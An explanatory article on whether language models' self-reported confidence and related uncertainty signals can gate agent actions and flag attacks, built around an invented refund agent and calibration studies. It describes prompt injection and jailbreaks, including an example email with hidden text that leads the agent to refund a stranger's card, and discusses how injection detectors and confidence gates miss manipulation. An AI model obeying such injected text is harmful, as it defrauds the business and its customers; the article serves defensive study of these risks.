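# Can a language model's self-reported uncertainty serve as a security signal?

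## What does it mean to use a model's uncertainty as a security signal?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each token from a probability distribution that it computes from all the text before. Companies now connect these models to email, databases and payment systems, and a model that can act through these connections is called an agent. Because models make mistakes, many applications also estimate how sure the model is and treat low confidence as a warning. That warning may not go off when someone has manipulated the model.

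An online shop might use a customer-service agent that reads incoming emails, looks up orders and can issue refunds. Its developer has instructed it to state, as a percentage, how sure it is that each refund is due. At 90% or above, the refund goes out automatically. Otherwise, an employee looks at the case. The shop is invented, but the parts exist. Microsoft describes an agent for its Dynamics 365 software that reads an email about a defective product, checks the warranty and sends a replacement confirmation with no human involved. Pega's *Setting the confidence threshold*, a training page for business software, shows developers how to make an email bot act only when a confidence score reaches a number they choose. That score comes from a text classifier, not from a chatbot's statement about itself, and the page presents the threshold as a way to reduce errors, without mentioning attackers.

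### The gate

A gate is a rule in the application that releases, blocks or escalates an answer or action according to a score. For example, *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a paper on AI agents that prescribe drugs, defines a gate that halts the agent and sends the case to a clinician when confidence falls below a threshold. Its questionnaire lists the AI company, the regulator and the reviewing clinician among the options for who should set that threshold.

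The figure of 90% need not be arbitrary. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive it from two costs. Say an employee's review costs $c_\ell$ and a wrong refund costs $c_w$. If the agent is right with probability $p$, acting costs $(1-p)\,c_w$ on average, while escalating costs $c_\ell$ whatever the answer. Acting is therefore cheaper once $p$ exceeds

$$\tau^* = 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

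When a wrong refund costs ten times as much as a review, the threshold is 90%. This assumes the agent's stated percentage is accurate. If the agent consistently overstates its chances by 15 points, the gate releases some refunds that have only a 75% chance of being due, and each of those costs the shop as much as two and a half reviews on average.

Some gates use the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers instead of asking it to state its confidence. *LoMASA* (2026), a sales assistant that prepares quotes for business customers, gives the model each decision as a multiple-choice question and reads off the probability of each option. If the confidence is too low, a second component tries, and if its confidence is also too low, a salesperson decides. Each threshold is the lowest value that keeps the error rate among accepted decisions at or below 10% on held-out cases. This is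 a sensible way to control error on cases that resemble the held-out ones, but an email written to fool the system may not resemble them.

Confidence can also be one condition among several. The rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) escalates when the estimated chance of success is too low, when the action is irreversible, or when the cost exceeds a budget. At the shop, a refund above the budget would go to an employee even at 99% confidence, so inflating the percentage wouldn't help an attacker get a large refund approved.

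### How an attacker reaches the agent

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text to the model, for instance in the shop's chat window, and indirect when the text is in something else the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. The refund agent reads email from strangers, so it is mainly exposed to indirect injection. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that the user is often the victim of an indirect attack, because the attacker is a third party who controls a resource the model reads.

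Prompt injection is possible because instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel, as NIST explain, much as in older SQL injection attacks, where text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers can deal with SQL injection by keeping code and data apart. Gakh and Bahsi (2025) point out in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* that this remedy falls short for language models, because instructions and data are both ordinary sentences and models tend to follow instructions wherever they appear. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, put prompt injection at the top of its 2026 list for language-model applications, for the third year running, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) adds that recorded incidents are still fairly few.

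A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user, who wants the output for themselves. NIST also sorts attacks by aim. An attacker could try to make the refund agent send money to the wrong person (integrity), reveal another customer's address (privacy), produce content the developer has ruled out (misuse), or become so disrupted that it can't serve anyone else (availability).

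### Four signals and the access each one needs

| Signal | What the application reads | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A number or phrase such as "90%" or "fairly sure" | The model's text |
| Hedging words | "Probably", "I could not confirm this", expressions of doubt | The model's text |
| Token probability | The probability the model assigned to each token it produced | Probabilities from the provider, or a copy of the model |
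| Sample agreement | The share of repeated answers to one question that match | Several runs of the question, with some randomness between them |

Token probability is the only one of these that a model always computes when it generates text. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes this point about the first three. The application has to ask for a stated number and interpret a hedge. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, which penalises long answers, so researchers often adjust for length. Entropy, a related measure, describes how widely the model's probability is spread over the possible next tokens or answers. Higher entropy means less certainty.

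Sample agreement is based on self-consistency, which *SecInfer* (2025) describes as sampling several responses and keeping the most frequent one. The share of responses that match it can also serve as a confidence score. If the shop runs the same email through the agent ten times and the agent approves the refund six times and declines it four times, agreement is 60%, and the contradiction is itself a reason to have someone review the request.

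These signals can disagree about the same answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model may have accurate token probabilities and inaccurate stated confidence, or the reverse, so a good result for one signal does not show that another is accurate.

Token probabilities have become hard to get from commercial services. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the developer guide to a model family released in November 2026, tells developers to remove requests for "logprobs", the logarithms of token probabilities. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether their absence was a bug, and the reply was that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return them. Anthropic's October 2025 documentation for an interface that mimics OpenAI's lists the same request as ignored and the field as always empty. Developers who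 build on these services have only the model's text and what they can learn by repeating a query. Repeated queries are also less flexible than before, since the GPT-6.2 guide tells developers to remove temperature, the setting that controls how much answers vary from run to run. To get token probabilities, developers would need an older service that still returns them or a model they run themselves.

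NIST lists withholding these probabilities among the measures that can make some attacks harder, because certain attacks use the probabilities to search for prompts that work. Withholding them also prevents developers from monitoring them as a security signal.

### Wrong, manipulated, forbidden

Suppose the refund agent receives three emails. In the first, a customer asks for a refund, and the agent misreads the purchase date and pays out on an expired warranty. The agent made a mistake, but nobody attacked it. The second email contains hidden text that tells the agent to send a refund to a stranger's card, and the agent complies, so someone has manipulated the model. In the third, the sender openly asks for another customer's delivery address, and the agent provides it. The address is correct and nobody tricked the agent, but the shop's rules forbid sharing it.

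Real incidents often combine these, since most attackers manipulate a model to get something forbidden. But each can happen alone. For example, a model that follows an injected instruction to approve a refund that was due anyway has been manipulated, even though its answer is right.

Product designers already treat the targets separately. OpenAI's library of ready-made checks for developers has separate tools for invented facts, for jailbreaks, and for harmful content and personal data. Its *Jailbreak Detection* tool does not flag a plainly dangerous request that involves no attempt at manipulation, because the content filter is meant to catch it.

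That tool and a related one, OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, also use a model's stated confidence, but about a different proposition. In the injection check, a model compares each proposed action with the user's request and outputs a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the action is to be out of line with the request. If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent tries to wire money, the number should be high, and the example configuration blocks the action at 0.7. A high number is the warning sign here, but in the refund agent it is a low number, because that number is the model's confidence that the refund is due. A developer could use either signal, but evidence about how well one works doesn't show how well the other does.

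Evidence that confidence tracks wrong answers does not show that it also tracks manipulation or forbidden output. People often assume it does, because the gate handles every low score the same way and the employee who receives the case might spot a fraud as readily as a misread date. But the employee sees only the cases the gate holds back. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju count a decision as correct when it matches a recorded human choice about, say, a loan or a hotel booking, and their framework includes no attacker. A hijacked agent may in effect be scoring whether it has carried out the injected instruction instead of whether the refund is due, so its 95% could be accurate but useless to the shop.

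*SecInfer* gives some direct reason for caution. It reports that self-consistency and similar methods had limited effect against prompt injection, and attributes this to their being designed for general capability. Because the finding concerns majority voting as a defence, it does not settle whether disagreement between answers would work as a warning of an attack. Research on security and research on uncertainty also seem largely separate, judging by *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a long survey that gives each subject a chapter. Its closing chapter on overlaps pairs security with fairness, privacy and AI-generated content, and uncertainty with alignment, hallucination and unfamiliar data, but never pairs security with uncertainty.

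### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers a well-calibrated model gives at 80%, 80% are right. The usual measure of a mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and average the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

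$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Discrimination is the ability to tell bad cases from good ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random bad case above a random good one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score gives 1. When the bad cases are wrong answers and the score is uncertainty, AUROC is the chance that the model is less confident in a random wrong answer than in a random right one, with ties again counting half.

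A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model attaches 80% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 80 of them right. All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the ECE is zero. But if we pair each of the 20 wrong answers with each of the 80 right ones, all 1,600 pairs tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. A gate set at 90% would send all 100 answers to an employee, and one set at 75% would release all 100, including the 20 errors.

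A model can also be poorly calibrated and still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. If the model gives 65% confidence to every right answer and 45% to every wrong one, the ECE is a poor 0.37, since the right answers deserved 100% and the wrong ones zero. But the AUROC is 1, and a gate at 55% would sort the answers without a mistake. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC the less useful of the two measures for deployment, because it ignores whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. That seems right for a person reading "90%" on a screen. For a gate, AUROC generally matters more, because a developer can move the threshold to suit a distorted scale, but no threshold can fix a score that fails to separate the cases. The cost formula behind the shop's 90% still needs calibrated numbers, however.

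Once the developer fixes a threshold, two rates describe the gate's performance. The true positive rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of bad cases that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags. If 100 emails carry an injection and the gate flags 60, the true positive rate is 60%. If it also flags 10 of 1,000 harmless emails, the false positive rate is 1%. A stricter gate raises both rates. To manage this trade-off, OpenAI suggests starting the jailbreak check at a threshold of 0.7, then raising it to 0.8 or 0.9 if too many harmless prompts set it off, or lowering it towards 0.6 to catch subtler attempts.

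AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no business would accept, so it can make a detector look better than it would be in use. In OpenAI's published test of the injection check, the default model had an AUROC of 0.99 but a true positive rate of zero at a 1% false positive rate. The test had only 97 harmless conversations, which partly explains the zero. One per cent of 97 is less than one, so a single harmless conversation with a top score was enough to produce it. But the jailbreak test had about 2,000 harmless conversations, and the same model, with an AUROC of 0.93, again caught nothing at a 1% false positive rate. A larger model caught nearly all the jailbreaks at that rate.

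All of these figures depend on which cases the researcher has labelled bad. If the label changes from "wrong refund" to "email with an injection", the AUROC may be quite different, even though the refund agent's percentages stay the same. It can even fall below 0.5, which would mean the agent tends to be more confident when it is following an attacker than when it is doing its job. The gate would then release hijacked refunds more readily than legitimate ones.

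## Do stated confidence and hedging words track whether an answer is right?

On ordinary questions with no attacker involved, a model's stated confidence usually gives some indication of whether its answer is right. How much it indicates varies widely with the model, the kind of question and how the application asks. Ordinary questions are the fairest test of the signal because developers mostly ask for confidence to catch ordinary mistakes, such as the refund agent's misread purchase date.

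### Ways of asking

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one along with its answer, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compares this with a variant in which the model gives its two best guesses, each with a probability, and the application keeps the more likely one. Averaged over four text-classification datasets, the variant raised the AUROC of Qwen3-32B, an open model, from 0.66 to 0.69. An application can also have the model reason at length before it answers and states its confidence.

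The application could also show the model its finished answer in a separate query and ask whether it is true. When the score is the token probability of the word "True", researchers call this P(True). In the two-turn conversations of *Not One Belief* (2026), P(True) was good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. It changed mainly when the user contradicted the answer, and barely changed when the user repeated the question or agreed with the answer.

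The wording of the request also affects stated confidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put the same 100 trivia questions to models from two families. Confidence stated with the answer tracked correctness very well, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, though these figures are rough because the two models made only 17 errors between them. The team then asked again about the same fixed answers, using reworded prompts with the same meaning. Stated confidence changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of decisions at a threshold of 0.8 flipped. If the refund agent behaved like this, rewording one line of its instructions could change the outcome of several refunds in every hundred.

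The number can shift like this because it is generated text, not a reading of some internal measure. The model produces "95%" token by token, like the rest of the sentence, and a different prompt makes different tokens likely. Nothing in ordinary text generation ensures that answers given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. The stated numbers do separate right answers from wrong ones in some tests, so *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, goes too far in concluding that models have learned how people express confidence but not how often people are right when they express it.

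In 2023, Tian and colleagues showed in *Just Ask for Calibration* that simple prompts can get useful probabilities from a model even when the developer sees only its text. Xiong and colleagues found that year in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that these probabilities are often too high, although more capable models tended to do better.

### ConfidenceBench

The most direct comparison of recent commercial models comes from July 2026, when ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 of them on 200 multiple-choice questions. The first author wrote the questions by hand, and the team keeps them private so that they don't end up in training data. There are 50 in each of four categories:

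- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it.
- Mathematics in which one rounding slip gives a plausible wrong answer.
- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter novel.
- Unknowable facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

Each question has four options. The team prompted each model to give a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100 for its confidence, and told it that 25 means a random guess. They ran every model on the full set three times. They counted each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would have made models that refuse hard questions look better than they are.

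The main measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\bar{B} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence scores 0.90, and a right one scores almost zero. Exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected score for stating $p$ is $0.7(1-p)^2 + 0.3p^2$, which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. Someone who picks among four options at random and always states 25% confidence has an expected score of 0.1875, which the team uses as a baseline.

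The last column below adds a second baseline, which is the score $a(1-a)$ of a model that gets a share $a$ of the questions right and always states $a$ as its confidence. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is only 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Brier score from always stating its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.182 |
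| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.076 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.078 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 | 0.214 |
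| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.188 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | 0.247 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are the clearest example of models with similar accuracy but different calibration. Both answered about 69% of the questions correctly, but Gemini's ECE was twice Sonnet's. Gemini's Brier score was also no better than it would have been if the model had stated 69% confidence every time, while Sonnet's was far better. Comparing the two on accuracy alone would miss this difference, which is large for an application that uses stated confidence as a gate.

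Five of the fifteen models did worse than the random guesser, although they got between 55% and 69% of the questions right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst by a wide margin. Nearly all its stated confidence levels were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little to do with whether the answer was right. It was also one of Google's newest models in the test, so newer models don't always do better. Size was a better predictor, since the larger model in each generation had the lower Brier score. More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 on the low reasoning setting to 0.117 on the standard one, then got slightly worse on high.

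The human baseline comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer's results were 88% in mathematics, 92% in spatial reasoning, 56% in word lookup and 28% on unknowable facts. These average 66%, but the table gives 70.5%, so one of the figures must be wrong. Two models matched this person, whereas the project's own undated website, ConfidenceBench's *Confidence Bench*, describes humans as far ahead of every model tested, though on a different scoring scale.

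A good score here may overstate how well a model would do behind a gate. The categories look very different from each other, so a model can earn much of its score by recognising that a question about a kiosk in Madrid is unanswerable and giving 25% as its confidence. The stronger models did this, and their stated confidence was if anything too low, since they guessed right more than a quarter of the time. The shop's agent would have less to go on, because an email whose purchase date it is about to misread looks much like any other.

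### Newer models and harder questions

Results for models released since then are mixed. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, sorts answers by stated confidence. In the condition it calls clean, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave 97 of its 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more, and 95% of those were right. Another 20 answers fell between 80 and 89, and 65% of those were right. Holding back every answer below 90 would have caught 8 of the 13 wrong answers, along with 18 of the 110 right ones. That filter is useful, though it lets 5 errors through. It would do little for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 or more.

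Models can be extremely overconfident on questions at the limit of their ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and then to state a probability for each. The probabilities averaged 62%, but the model settled only 10% of the conjectures. The expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.513 almost equals the gap between those two figures, which means the model overestimated itself across its whole range of stated probabilities and not just at the top. Part of this overconfidence comes from selection, because any forecaster who picks the problems that look most promising will tend to pick ones they have overrated. A gate that releases only high-confidence cases selects in the same way, so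 the effect isn't limited to mathematics.

On some tasks, a model's stated confidence gives almost no information about whether its answer is right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to guess which of several answers a teenager had written. Claude Fable 5's confidence correlated only weakly with being right (0.12). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o, the correlation was negative, so they were more confident on average when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 reported close to 88% nearly every time. The stated confidence was a much better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right.

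The task may affect overconfidence more than the model does. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) covers models that decide whether a text contains invented claims. Two GPT-6 models were overconfident by 16 and 18 percentage points on average. On one type of error, one of them was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 55% to 95%. Across the other models in the comparison, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model only 15%. So a confidence threshold tuned on warranty claims may be wrong for address changes, even with the same model.

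*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that the verdicts of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fit their stated confidence better than their predecessors' verdicts did. This removes one source of noise, but a verdict can be consistent with the model's stated confidence and still be wrong.

### Eight numbers

Models, like people, tend to reuse a few values when they state their confidence as a percentage. Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B label the sentiment of film reviews from SST-2, a standard dataset, and state its confidence each time. It used only eight values across the whole dataset (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98%), and more than half of its answers came with 95%. It used at most 12 values on each of the three other datasets, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern.

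A threshold can only separate answers that have different scores. If the refund agent used these eight values, moving its threshold from 91% to 95% would change nothing, because no score lies strictly between 90% and 95%. Moving it from 95% to 96% would send more than half of all cases to an employee. This limits how far a developer can make up for a distorted scale by moving the threshold. There may be only a handful of thresholds to choose from, and the one the cost formula gives may not be among them.

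On the film reviews, for example, the application rejected 23.6% of the labels at one threshold, and 97.9% of the rest were correct. Reaching 98% required the next available threshold, which rejected 39.7%, so gaining a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy meant rejecting another 16% of the labels.

Merdjanovska and colleagues recover finer scores by looking behind the digits. When a model writes "95", it has assigned a probability to every digit it could have written in each place. Their method takes the expected value:

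$$\text{confidence} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(x_i = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(x_{i+1} = d)$$

where $x_i$ is the tens digit and $x_{i+1}$ the units digit. If the model gave the tens digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the units digit was certain to be 5, the score would be 63 + 24 + 5 = 92 instead of 95. On the film reviews this produced 630 distinct values, and 98% accuracy now required rejecting only 28.1% of the labels.

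The finer scale makes it easier to set a threshold but barely helps identify wrong answers. Averaged over the four datasets, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE did not change. The method also needs token probabilities, so developers who see just the text still have only the eight numbers.

### "Probably" and "I think"

Language models learn from human writing, where hedging words are a more natural way to express uncertainty than percentages, so a model's hedging words might more accurately reflect its uncertainty. Two studies by a Yale group tested whether these words correspond to the model's internal state.

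The first paper, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, May 2026), tested whether a model uses each hedge at a consistent level of confidence. This is a lenient test, because a word like "perhaps" can be a usable signal even if the model's level differs from what people mean by the word, as long as it stays the same. For 13 models and 11 datasets, Liu and Cohan measured a model's average confidence in the sentences where it used each hedge. They estimated that confidence from sample agreement, by drawing more answers to the same question and counting how often these contradicted the sentence.

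Hedges were fairly stable within one kind of task. A hedge's average confidence on one part of a dataset differed from the confidence of individual sentences in the rest by 0.08 to 0.16. When the average was applied to a different dataset, the error grew to between 0.12 and 0.29. The averages for different hedges also fell within a narrow band, so "probably" and "possibly" indicated nearly the same confidence.

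For most models, whether the model hedges at all carries over from one task to another, but its choice of hedging words adds little. Liu and Cohan compared the order of each model's hedges across datasets, counting "no hedge at all" as one of the expressions. The rank correlation between datasets was 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without "no hedge at all", it fell to 0.27 and 0.39, respectively. An application that uses hedging as a warning could reasonably treat it as a yes-or-no flag.

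*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, June 2026) studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A second model scored how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1, and the team compared these scores with three estimates of the reasoning model's internal confidence. How well they matched depended on the estimate. Over whole chains of reasoning, decisive wording had a correlation of 0.63 with an estimate from token probabilities but only 0.10 with one from sample agreement. Hedging therefore reflects the probability the model gave its next few words much better than it reflects whether the model would make the same argument again, which is closer to what the shop wants to know.

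The wording of the reasoning was also a poor guide to whether answers were right. DeepSeek-R1-8B answered 76% of a set of legal questions correctly, but only 6% of those in HLE, a very hard expert exam. Its reasoning scored almost the same for decisiveness on both, at 0.67 and 0.68.

Training a model to reason can also change its tone much more than its confidence. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained on two million reasoning traces. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.96 to 0.58 after this training, while its internal confidence rose from 0.91 to 0.93 on one measure and fell from 0.91 to 0.82 on the other. The trained model wrote more second thoughts and self-corrections without being correspondingly less sure. A gate that counted hesitant phrases would therefore hold back many more of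 its answers without a matching drop in confidence to justify it. Prompts that told the models to be aware of their own uncertainty did not fix this mismatch.

Calibration and the meaning of hedges also vary by language. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested 23 open models in seven languages. Across methods, the models were best calibrated in English. Calibration was not significantly worse in French, but it was in German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese, and lower accuracy did not fully explain the gap. To turn hedges into numbers, the team asked native speakers what range of confidence each expression conveyed. On average, Italian speakers gave a range of 47% to 69% for Italian hedges, while Japanese speakers gave 34% to 60% for Japanese ones. If the refund shop translated its English list of warning phrases for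 customers in Japan, the list would probably flag a different share of emails.

The same study found that on multiple-choice questions, stated percentages were the worst calibrated of all the signals it compared, behind hedging words, sample agreement and token probabilities. Hedging was also a poor signal when the models had to answer without options, where the confidence it conveyed was off by about 49 percentage points on average (an ECE of 0.49). The models were small and medium-sized, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the ConfidenceBench results suggest that larger ones do better.

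### Reasoning before the number

The best evidence that stated confidence tracks correctness comes from models that reason before giving a number. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, controlled how long a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 could reason before it answered 270 questions. With no reasoning, its stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56. The AUROC rose to 0.80 with a few hundred tokens of reasoning and to 0.88 with much longer reasoning. Average confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers but fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

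On questions of pure fact, such as where the mathematician Charles Babbage was born, extra reasoning made confidence more informative without improving accuracy. With 200 tokens, AUROC on these questions rose from 0.66 to 0.84. This suggests that reasoning did not help only by making questions easier.

Podolak and Verma think that the model's confidence score summarises how much its written reasoning wavered between answers (Cambridge, or perhaps London), rather than reporting a hidden sense of certainty. When they gave only that reasoning to a second model, it produced very similar scores. The experiment covers one model, and it can't rule out an internal signal that the model uses only when it has room to write. But it suggests that a confidence score deserves much less trust when the model gives it straight away than when it considers other answers first.

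*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* supports this more broadly. Across six reasoning models and six datasets, it reports better calibration than in comparable models that do not reason, and attributes the advantage to the way the models adjust their confidence as they reason. This is compatible with the findings of Gani and colleagues, who measured the tone of each reasoning step, because the favourable results are about the confidence figure given at the end. An application can ignore hesitation in the reasoning and use only that final figure.

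### What training can fix

If the number is generated text, developers can train the model to generate better numbers. A common approach is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. One version, called RLCR, gives each attempt the reward

$$R = z - (c - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $c$ is the stated confidence. A wrong answer earns −0.90 at 95% confidence but only −0.09 at 30%, so the model has a reason to admit doubt.

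Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, show why this works less well than it should. Before training, three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than one answer in twenty, including on questions they got wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries. If the model states the value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the training signal for that value is

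$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $\eta_i$ is the model's internal score for $c_i$, $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating it, and $J$ is the average over all values. A model that says "30%" once in a thousand answers gets a signal a thousandth as strong for that number, however much better it would have scored. It mostly learns to move between a few high values, and the coarseness survives the training.

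Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples before reinforcement learning starts. The model answers each question 50 times. Each answer then gets a target confidence halfway between the share of attempts that were right and its own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 attempts were right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The team picks examples evenly across the range of targets so that the model also learns to state low confidence. The model learns only what confidence to state from wrong answers, not the reasoning that led to them.

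The training questions were all mathematical. The results for Qwen3-8B show what carried over to general reasoning:

| Training | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, general | ECE, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| RLCR | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
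| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

Training removed much of the overconfidence, and some of that improvement carried over to new subjects. Discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, improved a lot in mathematics but only modestly elsewhere. CalibSFT alone even worsened discrimination on general questions while nearly halving the calibration error, presumably because the model had learned to state lower confidence on all its answers. A gate has to separate right answers from wrong ones, so better calibration is less useful to it than better discrimination. Rewarding right answers alone barely improved calibration, so a model can become much more accurate without its stated confidence becoming a better guide to when it is wrong.

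Training also gave numbers an advantage over words. After the full training procedure, a model that stated probabilities to two decimal places had an AUROC of 0.86 in mathematics, compared with 0.80 for one that said "low", "medium" or "high". Developers who can train their own model therefore have little reason to prefer words.

A model's confidence scores may look well calibrated and still contradict each other. A runner who wins a race has also finished in the top three, so nobody should be more confident that she will win than that she will finish in the top three. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* tested models on such pairs and found that they gave lower confidence to the logically easier question 31% of the time, despite appearing well calibrated. Common methods that reduced calibration error left these contradictions in place, but training that directly penalised incoherent probabilities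 reduced them.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. They then tested the models on topics that were not in the training. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the two figures were measured differently. The first uses a number the model wrote, while the second uses a hidden-state probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The training also left the adapted models unable to answer questions, so the result shows what a model can learn about itself, not what a ready-made assistant would say.

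Yax and colleagues then asked what the trained score was tracking. For each question they computed the model's accuracy, which is the probability it gave to the correct option, and its consistency, which is how concentrated its probability was on any one option:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's answers and $M$ is the number of options. Accuracy and consistency are usually high together, because a competent model puts most of its probability on the right option. But when the model is confident in a wrong answer, consistency is high and accuracy is low. If it puts 97% on one wrong option out of four and 1% on each of the others, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88.

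On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the score tracked accuracy, with a correlation of 0.99 for Qwen3.5-9B. On medical topics the same model had not trained on, its score followed consistency (0.94) more closely than accuracy (0.81). The score was high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the level of pure guessing, although true accuracy was often near zero. On science and medicine questions, the scores of models trained on arithmetic tracked consistency instead of accuracy. The further a question was from the training data, the more the score reflected the model's consistency rather than its accuracy.

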